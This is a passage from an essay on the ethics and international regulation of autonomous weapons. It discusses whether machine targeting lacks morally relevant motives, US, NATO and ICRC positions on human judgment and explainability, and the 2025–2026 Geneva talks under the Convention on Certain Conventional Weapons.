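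A machine feels no hatred, so Purves and his co-authors add the example of a sociopath, who takes no pleasure in harming people but doesn't regard the harm as a reason against anything he does. He also obeys the rules. They think there is something wrong with letting him decide whom to kill, and that an autonomous weapon resembles him. An explanation of the weapon's model would list the inputs that led to an attack. Those inputs are explanatory reasons, like the weights behind a credit score, and adding more detail would not make them motives.

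Perhaps the weapon doesn't need motives, because its user has them. Suppose an armoured column is advancing on a town. A commander launches a weapon that can attack only tanks, only in one valley, and only between two and four o'clock. It may choose which tank to hit first, but she has already decided to destroy these tanks in order to protect the town. The preset limits make the weapon an extension of her will, much as a guided missile is. Michael Robillard defended a related view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). He argued that unless a weapon is a genuine agent, its so-called decisions are those of the people who built and deployed it. Salmanowitz reports the claim that such weapons may carry out people's intentions better than other weapons do.

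This reply is convincing for the valley, but much less so if the commander tells a weapon to attack armed men anywhere in a city for a month. Her reasons cover fewer of the weapon's choices when its limits are broader. She wants to defeat the enemy's fighters, but she hasn't considered the shopkeeper with a shotgun or the fighter trying to surrender. If the weapon kills either of them, she can't say it was carrying out a decision she made for a good reason.

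The objection also depends on how much motives matter. If Scanlon is right that motives seldom make an act impermissible, the racist soldier's killings could be permissible even though he is a dreadful person, and a machine's lack of motives is a weak reason to forbid its use. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that a machine's decisions are deficient in one respect, and leave open whether saving enough lives could make up for that.

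### What official texts ask for

US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers have to test the weapons realistically, including against enemies who adapt to them, and many of the weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology, but a weapon that met this requirement could still fail the ones on testing or human judgment.

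Under the "explainability and traceability" principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review and validation procedures. NATO doesn't say how much understanding is appropriate. An engineer and a pilot would presumably need different amounts, as Wood would expect. Reliability is a separate principle, under which each application must have a well-defined use and be tested for it.

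The ICRC's 2021 position comes closest to separating the problems an explanation could fix from those it couldn't. The ICRC called for bans on two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack human beings. A manufacturer might escape the first ban by making a weapon more predictable and easier to explain, but no change to the software would exempt a weapon aimed at people from the second.

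The ICRC based the second ban partly on ethical concerns about human dignity and partly on the law's protection of civilians and of wounded or surrendering fighters. It wanted states to regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets and where, for how long and in what situations they are used, and by keeping a human supervisor who can intervene. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) again recommended a ban on weapons that target people directly. It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out a bridge or a house that fighters are using.

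### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent the last three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. One draft, its *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that real-time learning can't significantly change a mission without human intervention. It also ruled out transferring responsibility to machines.

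The experts agreed on a final version on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability disappeared, as did a reference to ethical considerations. The December 2025 draft used none of those four terms, so they were probably added during the final year.

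The agreed text still requires that people can understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said this at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If states took the requirement seriously, it would achieve much of what the missing words would have, because an army can't understand what effects to expect from a weapon it can't predict. But the removal of "traceability" may matter more after an attack, when investigators have to find out what happened.

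At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The parties then met for a review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The proposal failed, and the conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

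About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports.

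The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty in 2028 as well. Some observers told Reuters that states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention produced only partial limits. They agreed on a ban within about a year, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
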